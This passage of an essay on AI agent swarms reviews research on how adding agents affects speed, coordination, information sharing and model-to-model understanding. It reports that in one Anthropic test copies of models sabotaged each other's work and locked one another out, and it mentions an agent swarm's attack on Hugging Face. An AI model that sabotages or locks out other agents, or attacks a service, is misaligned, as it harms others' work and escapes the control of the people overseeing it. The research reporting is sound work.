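Another reason to use several agents is that the evidence for a scientific claim may come from several fields. Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Cross-domain benchmarks reveal when coordinated AI agents improve scientific inference*, built four tests of this kind. Three of them ask a system to tell real cases from similar-looking controls. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen real case ranks above a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5:

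| Task | Coordinated agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the spread of insect- and tick-borne diseases | 0.944 | 0.736 |
| Telling planets around other stars from false alarms | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| Recognising past scientific revolutions | 0.969 | No lower for the best simpler method |

On the fourth task, which turned the structure of molecules into musical harmony, the agents did not beat the best standard chemical method.

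The large gain on diseases may not come from coordination. Signs of an outbreak come from climate records, ecological surveys and medical reports, and what Wang and Buehler call the single-agent baseline is a formula that counts how many of these three kinds of signal are present. The coordinated system also uses the dates when the signals first appeared. Those dates may account for its entire advantage, and a single agent could use them just as well. The comparison also did not match the number of tokens the two sides used.

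The samples are also small. The planet task has 12 planets and 12 false alarms, which make 144 possible pairs, so the difference between 0.955 and 0.951 is less than one pair. Wang and Buehler credit the agents on this task with a clearer record of which evidence supports each conclusion, not with better accuracy. On scientific revolutions, citation data alone accounted for most of the performance, so specialists in other kinds of evidence had little to add.

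### Which failures persist

Cemri, Pan and colleagues catalogued 14 ways teams of agents fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the catalogue has three groups: specification failures, which arise from how the task and roles are set up; misalignment between agents, which includes misunderstandings and conflicting work; and verification failures, which happen when nobody checks a result properly. People who classified the same failures agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 means complete agreement.

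Anthropic's tests of several model generations show that some of these failures have since become less common. Anthropic gave swarms of up to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Swarms of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents and 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, this was largely because agents kept to their own files, which prevented conflicts but also meant they didn't collaborate. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

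Clearer roles did not help much, whether Anthropic named the teams that agents should form or appointed one agent as chief executive. Agents remained weak at checking work in every generation. All the games they made were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people could not follow, even when the agents had merged their code without trouble. With most models, groups of agents also still overlook decisive facts that only one member knows.

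In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. Copies of every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement, whereas 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating, and their greater skill let them do it faster.

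## Scaling curves: what each added agent contributes

A test of one agent against one team gives only two points on a curve. Forecasts about thousands of copies require the rest of the curve, including how much the fiftieth agent adds and whether the thousandth adds anything. In autumn 2026, Toby Ord published a short post, *Swarm Scaling*, that quantified what added agents contribute.

### Half the time for twice the tokens

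Clark reports that Ord treats a swarm as a new form of inference scaling, which means using more computing power while a model works on a problem instead of while it trains. One agent can use more by thinking for longer, whereas a swarm does so by having several agents think at once.

In Ord's comparison, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. If the single agent needs one million tokens, the swarm needs two million, or 500,000 per agent. All four write at the same time, so in theory the swarm finishes in half the time. Four agents therefore count as two workers:

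4^λ = 2, so λ = 0.5

More generally, if N agents need k times as many tokens as one agent, they count as N/k workers. The swarm's token ratio is only approximate, and with such a small team, λ is sensitive to its exact value. If the swarm had needed 1.5 times as many tokens, λ would be 0.71; at 2.5 times, it would be 0.34. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which implies a λ between 0.48 and 0.70. The four-agent figure is near the bottom of that range.

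If λ stayed the same at every size, larger swarms would compare with a single agent as follows:

| Agents | Time if λ is 0.5 | Tokens if λ is 0.5 | Time if λ is 0.7 | Tokens if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 times | 38% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 32% | 3.2 times | 20% | 2 times |
| 100 | 10% | 10 times | 4% | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 times | 0.8% | 8 times |

The swarm always uses more tokens for the same result, so the main reason to use it is speed. Zhao's article *明天，GPT-5.6最强旗舰Sol将亮相！*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts the price of output from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million tokens. At that price, a single agent writing 100 tokens a second for ten days would produce 86 million tokens and cost about $2,600. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred agents would finish in one day but cost $26,000, so a single agent is the better choice for anyone who can wait ten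 days.

Faster chips also save time, without any coordination. OpenAI planned to offer Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. At that speed, the single agent would finish in 32 hours.

### Past the limit of one context

These calculations assume that a single agent can keep thinking productively indefinitely. Ord accepted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that this may not hold. The usual scaling curves stop before an agent fills its context, which for GPT-5.6 Sol takes one million tokens. After that, the agent has to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary, which is called compaction. Ord guesses that the single agent's curve flattens somewhat at that point, and that a larger swarm may become competitive after many millions of tokens and repeated compaction.

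Agents in a swarm also rely on summaries, because they can't read all of each other's reasoning. Ord suggests that reading a colleague's summary may not be very different from continuing from one's own. But in the existing data, the swarms' results already reflect the information lost in summaries, while the single agents' results don't yet.

The agent in the ten-day example would fill its context more than 80 times. A λ measured on short tasks could therefore understate how well swarms would do on long research projects, where a single agent also loses track of its earlier work. Ord thinks this effect may be real but finds it hard to pin down.

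### Is it the same λ as for people?

Clark concludes that swarms behave much like human teams, since both get diminishing returns from extra members. Kortum's patent estimates for people (0.1 to 0.6) overlap with Ord's estimates for agents (roughly 0.5 to 0.7), but the two sets come from very different comparisons.

Ord compares agents working in parallel with one agent working for longer on the same task. The human equivalent would be comparing what ten researchers achieve in one year with what one researcher achieves in ten. Patent records can't be used for that comparison because they relate the research spending of a company or an economy to the number of inventions. Estimates based on them therefore include losses from rivalry and from hiring less able people, which a swarm doesn't have.

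Without those losses, the human figure would presumably be higher. If a λ of 0.5 for a country's researchers corresponded to 0.8 for a well-run laboratory, copies with a λ of 0.5 would match the published human figure but coordinate much worse than the laboratory. Ord's method may also overstate the figure for agents on laboratory work, because token counts leave out time spent waiting for experiments, which limits what extra people can add.

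Ringelmann's rope-pullers, with a λ of 0.66, are closer to Ord's swarm in one respect, because the same people did the same job alone and together. But pulling a rope didn't require them to divide up ideas or explain anything to each other. A human figure comparable to Ord's would require teams of different sizes to work on the same research problem until each reached the same standard.

### Why Ord wanted a lower number

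Ord had hoped that λ for agents would be lower, because a low value would make an intelligence explosion less likely. The reasoning follows from Jones's growth formula. Suppose that better software lets a laboratory run proportionally more agents on the same chips. The number of agents N then grows in step with the stock of knowledge A, so that

new ideas per year ∝ A^(λ + φ)

If λ + φ is greater than 1, each advance speeds up the next by more than the last one did, and the growth rate keeps rising. If the sum is less than 1, the growth rate falls. With a hypothetical φ of 0.4, the growth rate falls if λ is 0.5 (a sum of 0.9) and keeps rising if λ is 0.7 (a sum of 1.1). Ord's range includes both outcomes.

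The calculation also assumes that λ is the same for a million agents as for four, which Trammell's ceiling would rule out.

### Speed or harder problems

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that large swarms will get far on the hardest problems. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that more agents help a lot with speed but much less with intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, gains in intelligence shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He calls these some of the strongest diminishing returns he has found anywhere in AI.

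He compares the experimental results with the gains assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, using one chart that runs to 100 agents and another that runs to a billion. At a billion agents, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments. In the second chart, each curve is scaled so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, so the gap depends entirely on the curves' shapes beyond ten agents.

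Two simple curves show how much the shape matters. On one, output is N^0.5, as with a λ of 0.5. On the other, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount:

| Agents | Gain if output is N^0.5 | Gain if each tenfold increase adds the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| 100 | 4.2 units | 2 units |
| 1 billion | 14,600 units | 9 units |

The curves differ by a factor of two at 100 agents, which noisy experiments could easily miss, but by a factor of about 1,600 at a billion. Naam's second chart is therefore much weaker evidence than his first, and so are the optimistic forecasts he uses it to criticise.

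Ord and Naam may be describing the same behaviour in different units. Suppose a single agent gains ten points on a test each time its tokens increase tenfold. With a λ of 0.5, a hundred agents perform like one agent with ten times the tokens, so they gain ten points. A billion agents perform like one with about 31,600 times the tokens and gain 45 points. The swarm's output grows as N^0.5 when measured in tokens, and its score rises five points with each tenfold increase in agents.

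How much the extra work helps research depends on whether the problems can be solved separately. If a field has many unsolved problems of similar difficulty, ten times as much effective work solves about ten times as many. But if each discovery builds on the last and takes ten times as much work, the same increase yields only one more discovery. Naam has the second case in mind when he doubts that billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

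In an earlier essay, Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. If tokens were the only thing that had changed, that would correspond to an exponent of about 0.1, as low as Kortum's lowest estimate for people. But experiments also need chips, and the token count included everything OpenAI's staff used models for, so the figures are weak evidence of how well agents coordinate.

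Naam says his conclusion could change because agents might become much better at dividing problems among themselves, though how much better may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems. He admits he has less experimental data than he would like, and has made predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he describes as a natural experiment. He also leaves open whether swarms can produce the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improving AI might need.

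### Replies to the sceptics

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the argument matters while the models are improving steadily. Their improvement is a good reason not to infer slow progress from a low λ, but it doesn't affect Naam's point about the number of agents.

Smith also mentions that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a result shows that a swarm can take part in solving a very hard problem. Learning what the extra agents contributed would require giving one agent the same number of tokens or rerunning the problem with a tenth of the swarm.

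Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects returns to rise as engineers work out how to make agents coordinate productively. He cites the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in which he says the group achieved more than its members would have separately. On this view, Ord measured λ for one generation of models and harnesses, and it could be higher next year.

The experiments with assigned and self-chosen tasks support Clark to some extent, since changing only how agents divided the work turned a speed-up into a slowdown. Training agents to co-operate, as Epoch AI expected developers to do, could also change λ. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives instructions for training agents to communicate, with a small example that takes five hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and costs about $50. It warns that combining agents' contexts through communication does not by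 itself improve performance.

Commercial models already offer swarms as a setting. Zhao reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and Sol Ultra, which uses several agents, scored 91.9%. Ultra therefore failed 28% fewer tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' rule that extra agents stop helping once one agent succeeds about 45% of the time, and with their finding that centralised teams did worse than single agents on an earlier version of the test. But part of the gain may come from a larger token budget. We can't convert the gain into a λ without knowing how many agents and tokens were used for each score.

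### Curves that turn down

With a constant λ above zero, every extra agent makes the swarm at least slightly faster. But in several experiments, adding agents eventually reduced performance. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test with groups of 4 to 128 agents on one synthetic task, where performance rose up to 16 agents and then fell. In CooperBench, performance already fell from two agents to three.

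In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) counted the tokens that teams of 1 to 32 agents used to build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. All the agents were copies of the model Kimi K2 with fixed roles, such as product manager, architect and engineer.

Total token use rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent first fell, reached a minimum at about eight agents on seven of the applications and at six on the other, and then rose again. An invented formula reproduces this pattern:

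total tokens (in thousands) = 64 + 2n + n²

Here 64 is the work the team does once, however many agents it has, 2n is the work of instructing the n agents, and n² is the work of communicating between pairs.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,000 | 67,000 |
| 8 | 144,000 | 18,000 |
| 32 | 1,152,000 | 36,000 |

Wu and colleagues describe teams of about eight agents as the most efficient, measured by tokens per agent. But a customer who wants one application pays for the total number of tokens, which is lowest with a single agent.

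Tokens per agent can still serve as a rough guide to time, which is how Ord uses them. If the agents in the invented example all work simultaneously and produce equally good applications, eight of them finish 3.7 times as fast as one, which gives a λ of 0.63. Thirty-two finish only 1.9 times as fast as one, whereas extrapolating from measurements of up to eight agents would have predicted about nine times.

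It is less certain whether the real teams slowed down in this way. As Wu and colleagues point out, tokens per agent don't directly measure quality or elapsed time, and some agents may have waited while others worked. A team of 32 may also be too large for a birthday reminder, just as 32 people would be. The minimum at eight comes from small applications and one workflow, and a project with hundreds of separate parts could reach its minimum with a much larger team.

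Wu and colleagues also tried to limit communication overhead by using Brooks's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team. A coordinator divides the task and combines the results, and specialists talk to each other directly only when their parts depend on one another. The resulting applications were about as good as those from other multi-agent systems and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer. The delay is a serious drawback for a swarm because speed is its main advantage.

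### What the agents pass on

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) proposes a measure of coordination overhead called contextual transaction cost. It includes the tokens and time spent on each handover, the details lost when an agent shortens its notes, gradual changes in meaning, and the work of checking what arrives. This is broader than a count of messages, because an agent can receive a message and still lack what it needs. An extra agent is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed this overhead plus the cost of computing.

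Liu then scores a group by a formula that penalises expensive success:

collective efficiency = quality × chance of success / (1 + k × cost)

The constant k sets how heavily costs count. Suppose k is 0.5, and a small group produces work of quality 0.80 with a 90% chance of success at a cost of 1. Its efficiency is 0.48. Adding agents raises quality to 0.85 and the chance of success to 95%, but it also raises the cost to 2, so efficiency falls to 0.40. With a k of 0.1, the larger group would score higher, 0.67 to 0.65, so the best team size depends partly on how much the user cares about cost.

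Much of Liu's evidence is simulated, including 8,000 artificial tasks, each carried out by seven kinds of organisation, and scaling experiments that vary how the agents communicate and how strongly their errors are correlated. Liu also recorded real language models working on software repair, questions about long documents, legal review and summaries of scientific literature. Groups organised like human committees or hierarchies often did badly when this added handovers that lost information, while groups with a shared, lasting record did better. The real runs deserve more weight here because a simulation that builds in a loss at each handover will favour groups with fewer handovers.

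### One record or many results

The curve also depends on whether a team needs one excellent result or many useful ones. Chai scores simulated swarms both ways. Coverage is the share of a research task's steps that the agents finish, and the best score is the value of the best recipe among those steps. Only the best tenth of similar tasks reach a value of 1.

In a typical simulated task, the best recipe in the graph is worth about 0.83. Adding agents to search that graph cannot beat this value, however well they coordinate. But Chai also allows for independent attempts at the same task, each exploring its own graph. About one graph in six contains a recipe worth at least 0.95.

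Sixteen agents could therefore share one graph or work on sixteen separate ones. If they shared one, they could at best divide its roughly 3,000 units of work into 188 each, and would typically end up with a recipe worth 0.83. If they worked separately, each would need the full 3,000 units, but there would be a 95% chance (1 − (5/6)^16) that at least one of them found a recipe worth 0.95. The extra agents add speed when they share a graph, as Naam says, but on separate graphs they improve the likely result without any coordination.

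That second calculation assumes that the attempts differ. Chai's simulation randomly sets how promising each attempt is, but copies of a model often start in the same direction. Five of the six separate agents run by Gao and colleagues did so.

Pal, Wang and Buehler, quoted by Downes (2026) in *SwarmWorld*, found a similar division when they compared agents sharing a simulated world with agents working alone. Interaction helped most when the agents had to build and maintain a whole set of connected technologies, and less when the aim was "only to find one record-setting object". The physicists' swarm is a counterexample because it was searching for a record and still beat isolated agents with the same quota.

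The agents in SwarmWorld also limited how much coordination they needed. Without instructions, they came to specialise as explorers, builders or maintainers, and they formed neighbourhoods linked by a few well-connected members. This scales much better than having every agent talk to every other. A thousand agents in neighbourhoods of ten have 4,500 pairs within neighbourhoods, plus the links between them, instead of 499,500 pairs.

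## Experiments in which agents must share information or files

In most of the experiments so far, one agent with enough tokens could have done the whole job. That stops being true when a project has more documents than fit in one context, because each agent then has information the others need. Researchers simulate this by splitting facts, data or files among agents, so a team must communicate to succeed. People did better than copies of a model in both tests that included people, but a few of the newest models lose much less performance than earlier ones.

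### Collecting facts and searching in parallel

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, explain why pooling information gets harder as a team grows. Suppose each of N agents holds one piece of information, and one of them has to collect the rest. That takes N − 1 transfers. In each, the sender has to pass on its piece, and the collector has to read it and record it correctly. If every transfer independently succeeds with probability q, then

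chance of collecting everything = q^(N−1)

With q at 95%, the collector succeeds 86% of the time in a team of four, 46% in a team of 16 and 0.6% in a team of a hundred. The team of 16 needs transfers that work 99% of the time to do as well as the team of four. Real teams can do better, because agents can ask again for a missing piece and several of them can try to collect the full set.

By contrast, adding agents helps when they are searching for something that any one of them could find alone. If each agent independently finds it with probability p, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, that chance is 19% for four agents, 56% for 16 and 99.4% for 100. A group of 100 agents could therefore search very well even if it is very bad at pooling what its members know.

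### One calculation split among many agents

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on 30 calculations. It divided the data among 2 to 100 copies of a model, which could message each other or share files. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one copy can collect a result from each of the others. On the middle tasks, such as computing a running total, each copy mainly needs results from its neighbours. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting a long list, any copy may need data from any other.

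They compared each team with a single agent that had all the data:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (success rate of k agents / success rate of one fully informed agent)

On the hardest tasks with two agents' worth of data, for example, a single copy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time and a pair 41%, so the cost was 1 − 41/80, or 49%. The costs for this model were:

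| Agents | Easiest tasks | Middle level | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The total amount of data grew with the team, which made the work harder for the single agent too. With 50 agents' worth of data, the single agent solved only 27% of the hardest tasks and the team solved none, which the table shows as a 100% loss. The improvement on the middle level between 50 and 100 agents probably means little, since by then the single agent succeeded only 13% of the time and the team 5%.

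This measure differs from team efficiency. A value of zero would mean only that fifty agents did as well as one. Using fifty is worthwhile only if one agent can't hold all the data, and in these tests one always could. The tests also required every agent to submit the right answer, whereas a research team needs only one correct result that the others accept.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into three overlapping kinds. In 37% of the runs they examined, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. For example, one agent in a team of 100 submitted after hearing from only 28. In 30% of runs, agents submitted different answers. In one such run, 86 of 100 agents submitted the same number, and the rest submitted eleven other numbers among them. In 29%, agents had received all the data but miscalculated, which is a failure of arithmetic more than of teamwork.

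The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When looking for the largest number, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the best arrangement for that task. On the hardest tasks, having a leader made results worse because the leader received more data than it could process. The tests covered only three open-weight models. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3.1, did better than GPT-OSS-120B but solved none of the hardest tasks with fifty or more agents.

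### Facts that nobody mentions

In a hidden profile, each member holds a decisive fact that the others lack, but unlike in a calculation, agents don't know that the others hold data they need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this design into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 decisions, and tests 15 models on it. Single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with only 30.1% for groups whose members each held some of the facts.

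The researchers traced the failure to agents not sharing all their facts. On three of the tasks, groups of four copies of GPT-4.1 were right 23% of the time. When every agent had to state all its facts in the first round, they were right 97% of the time. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion each round didn't help (10% were right), so forgetting was not the problem. The agents could reason well from all the facts but did not realise that each of them might know facts the others didn't.

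Weaker measures helped less. Warning agents that the others might know different things raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Making one of the four agents a dissenter raised it to 49%, which is more than this approach achieved in some human experiments, but adding a second dissenter lowered it to 34%. The harness's instructions limited each message to one or two sentences, which may have caused part of the failure, although that was enough room for the single fact that only the sender knew.

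Li and colleagues also recruited 96 people online, in 24 groups of four, and gave them the same three tasks with 15 minutes to chat. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement discussion achieved, from the accuracy before it to the accuracy with all the facts:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts from the start | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
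| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| Copies of GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

The copies made better decisions than the people when fully informed, but they coordinated worse. This is one of the few experiments that test both people and copies in groups and with all the facts, although the people were strangers and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models, scored 67% in groups and 98% with all the facts. It lost about a third of its accuracy, close to the people's 36%, but its scores cover the full set of tasks rather than these three.

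Anthropic ran its own hidden-profile experiments, with 400 discussions for each model. In each discussion, four copies of the model considered a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. For most models, groups reached a majority for the right option in only 17% to 36% of discussions. Four agents tossing coins would do so 31% of the time (the chance of at least three heads), so discussion helped many of these groups little or not at all.

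Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. Greater skill at judging the evidence can't explain most of its lead over the other models, since all the models were almost perfect when fully informed. Mythos 5 agents must have been better at bringing out the decisive facts, at believing the agent that held them, or both. They lost about 15%, which is less than human groups lost in any hidden profile described here, but no one has given people Anthropic's tasks, which may be easier than the classic ones.

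### Do copies understand each other better?

Copies of one model have learned the same vocabulary and habits, which should help them understand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes. Two agents received the same small maze, with about half of the squares hidden from each, so that between them they could see all of it. They had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single agent received either the complete maze or both partial maps. Giving one agent both partial maps separates the difficulty of combining them from the difficulty of working with another agent.

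Of the 32 models tested, about a third did significantly worse with two partial maps than with one complete map. Nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. In one run, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the other copy read them as column then row. They didn't notice the mistake because the start and goal lay on the diagonal, where the row and column numbers are the same.

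Identical training therefore didn't guarantee a shared convention. The stronger model, o3, avoided the problem by defining its coordinate system in its first message. When o3 started a conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 on average (1 is a complete solution), compared with 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini started. When GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 tended to copy its vaguer style.

Copies had some advantage over mixed pairs. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. If different models disagreed in half of their conversations, copies would disagree in 37.5%. Two of the weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each did better with their own copies than with each other. But Claude Sonnet 4 paired with either of two other companies' models scored higher than those models paired with their own copies, though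 the difference was within the margin of error.

Fewer disagreements help only if the agents are right. Grok 3 mini was one of the best partners because it objected to wrong moves. In one run, it persuaded a Gemini model that had misread the maze to correct its mistake. A second copy of that Gemini model would have agreed with the mistake if it had misread the maze in the same way.

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. Models spent more of the game communicating when their partner was a different model than when it was a copy. That might mean that copies need fewer words, or that they assume too much. When five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each played with a copy of themselves, none completed any of ten missions in real time, while ten pairs of people completed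 2.8 on average. The worst human pair completed no missions but solved 18 of the 34 puzzles on the bombs, more than the 15 that all the models solved between them.

This is weak evidence about coordination because the models also misread the pictures, and Parekh and colleagues had turned off extended reasoning because it took too much of the available time. When the clock stopped while the models wrote, two of the five each completed one mission. People had the advantage of speaking aloud, and the models had a perfect record of the conversation.

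### Passing internal states

Copies of one model could in principle avoid misunderstandings in a way people can't, by sharing their key-value caches instead of text. The cache holds numbers that a model computes for every token as it reads and then uses to write what comes next. These numbers mean the same thing to every copy with the same weights, so a harness can load one agent's cache into another, which then continues as if it had read and written everything the first one had.

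The simplest use is to split one agent into several. For example, after an agent has spent 200,000 tokens learning a large code base, a harness can turn it into ten agents that know the code equally well, without the orientation that each new session of Carlini's compiler project required. Anthropic mentions this ability to fork agents at will as one reason why rules for human organisations may not suit agents.

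Bringing the ten copies back together is harder. A copy could work out everything in the cache by reading the full transcript, so passing the cache on mainly saves reading time. The cache also takes up as much of the context as the transcript, so the agents still can't share everything they produce. A harness can't simply join separate caches end to end either, because the stored numbers for each token depend on everything before it. The firm Dwarkesh Patel describes, in which copies exchange thoughts directly, would need a way to compress internal states and merge them.

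The agents in these experiments all communicated through text. A better channel would have prevented the mix-up over coordinates. In HiddenBench, agents could easily have put the missing fact into words, so sending their whole state would help only by sparing them from deciding what was worth mentioning. For a few facts, a rule that makes every agent list what it knows does the same with far fewer resources.

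### Working on the same files

Agents that share files can undo each other's work even when each knows everything it needs. In *CooperBench*, which has more than 600 pairs of programming tasks that can conflict, pairs of agents succeeded on average 30% less often than one agent doing both tasks. Anthropic's fantasy game project tested the same skill on a larger scale, with 10 to 80 agents that shared a forum and a store of code.

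With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that agents merged fell steeply as the team grew from 10 to 80. To tell teamwork from merely staying out of each other's way, Anthropic also measured code sharing, which is how much of the code in an agent's files others had written. Files count in proportion to how much of them the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a score of 18%:

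(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

Only Sonnet 5 both scored relatively high and merged most of its changes, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by working in separate files.

Agents may have good reason to keep to separate files. Human programmers also divide up code, and experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues found that assigning work in advance was much faster than letting agents divide it among themselves. But the parts of a game have to fit together, and agents that never touch each other's code can't repair a poor fit between the parts. The results show that copies are getting better at sharing code, but not how they compare with people, because no human team attempted the same game.

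### From one model generation to the next

Newer models coordinate better in several of these tests, but the gains come in jumps and don't simply follow general ability. Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic's most capable line. On HiddenBench, versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini, although they reasoned better when given all the facts. Anthropic found that hidden profile results improved with model intelligence, but concluded from its experiments as a whole that coordination doesn't naturally follow from intelligence.

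Besides sharing facts, agents have to decide whose facts to believe. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them carefully. Newer models were better at this. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A more trusting agent would do better with hidden profiles but worse on this test, so a model that does well on both must be judging the evidence better.

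The most recent comparison is *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* by Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026). They ran five copies of each of 13 models. Each agent had to predict the output of eight unknown mathematical functions but could test only eight inputs per function. All five copies had the same functions, so they could have pooled their results to get up to 40 measurements of each. The researchers gave the agents a message board but did not instruct them to use it or tell them that their tasks were the same.

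Three models gained substantially from the board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, which is 85% of the possible improvement. On this scale, always guessing the average scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.113 and 0.104. Both scored higher than Argon when working alone but lower once the board was available.

Argon's agents did better because they planned together earlier. In a run that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely, they asked each other not to use their measurements until they had agreed who would test what. Astra's agents, working on the same functions, didn't compare results until they had used seven of their eight measurements. Copies of Claude Fable 5.1 mostly worked alone and then posted summaries that hardly any other agents read, and three other Claude models posted nothing.

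The silent models might have coordinated well if someone had asked them to, as Anthropic did in its game project. The experiment measures both whether agents think of cooperating and how well they do it, and a harness can give them the idea in one sentence. The contrast between Argon and Astra is more informative because both sets of agents chose to communicate, but one organised itself much better. Eichhorn and colleagues suggest that shared training may help copies find each other and agree on a format, but didn't test mixed groups.

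### Training agents to cooperate

Results from models trained to work alone may soon be out of date if developers start training models for teamwork. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that developers would do so. Early users had to tell models to think step by step, until developers trained models to do it unprompted. Instructions that fix each agent's role should become unnecessary in the same way. An agent in the middle of a task also has more information than its designer had about how many helpers the task needs and how to split it. With enough trial and error, it could learn not to start fifty agents on a simple job.

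Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, held the opposite view for most of the following year. He thought people would have to design organisations for agents much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong. His main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which thousands of agents exchanged ideas with very little structure imposed from outside. He also describes asking OpenAI's programming tool Codex for article ideas. Codex started three agents on its own, and thirteen after he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

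These examples show that agents can now divide up work without a human manager, but not how much effort the agents wasted. The 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes project could indicate good communication or a lot of noise. Anthropic's game project supports Mollick in one respect, because assigned roles barely helped, but the games were bad with or without them.

Researchers are trying several ways of teaching coordination. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, as John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports, a team built an artificial market in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialise. Jha and colleagues instead trained copies of one small model by rewarding the whole team:

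reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

Success is 1 if at least one agent submits the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its tokens earns a reward of 0.875, which every agent receives whether or not it submitted the answer. This gives agents a reason to use tokens to help each other. When each agent was rewarded only for its own success, cooperation broke down.

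In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to return all the numbers in order. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four, then tested teams of eight, which solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative with the same budget. The ratio can be this large only because the alternative solved at most 4% of the problems. In a second task, agents searched for the exit from a branching set of rooms. Communication reduced repeated work by nearly half and raised the success rate by up to 9.4 percentage points over agents that had trained and searched alone.

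The tasks are far simpler than research, and the models have about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest open ones. Training on number lists may not help an agent decide which failed experiment to report to other agents. Still, the trained teams started with no roles or leader, and their members came to take different approaches to a problem despite having the same weights.

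## Measurements of how alike copies are, and what shared errors cost

Copies tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes unless developers train them as a team, as Jha and colleagues did. This does little harm when ten agents write separate parts of a program. It matters more when agents vote on an answer, review each other's work or decide what to try next, because a second agent's opinion is only useful if it can differ from the first agent's.

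### The effective number of agents

Suppose N agents each estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure, and the team uses the average of their estimates. Each agent's error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size, squared), and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average combines N terms for single agents and N(N − 1) terms for pairs:

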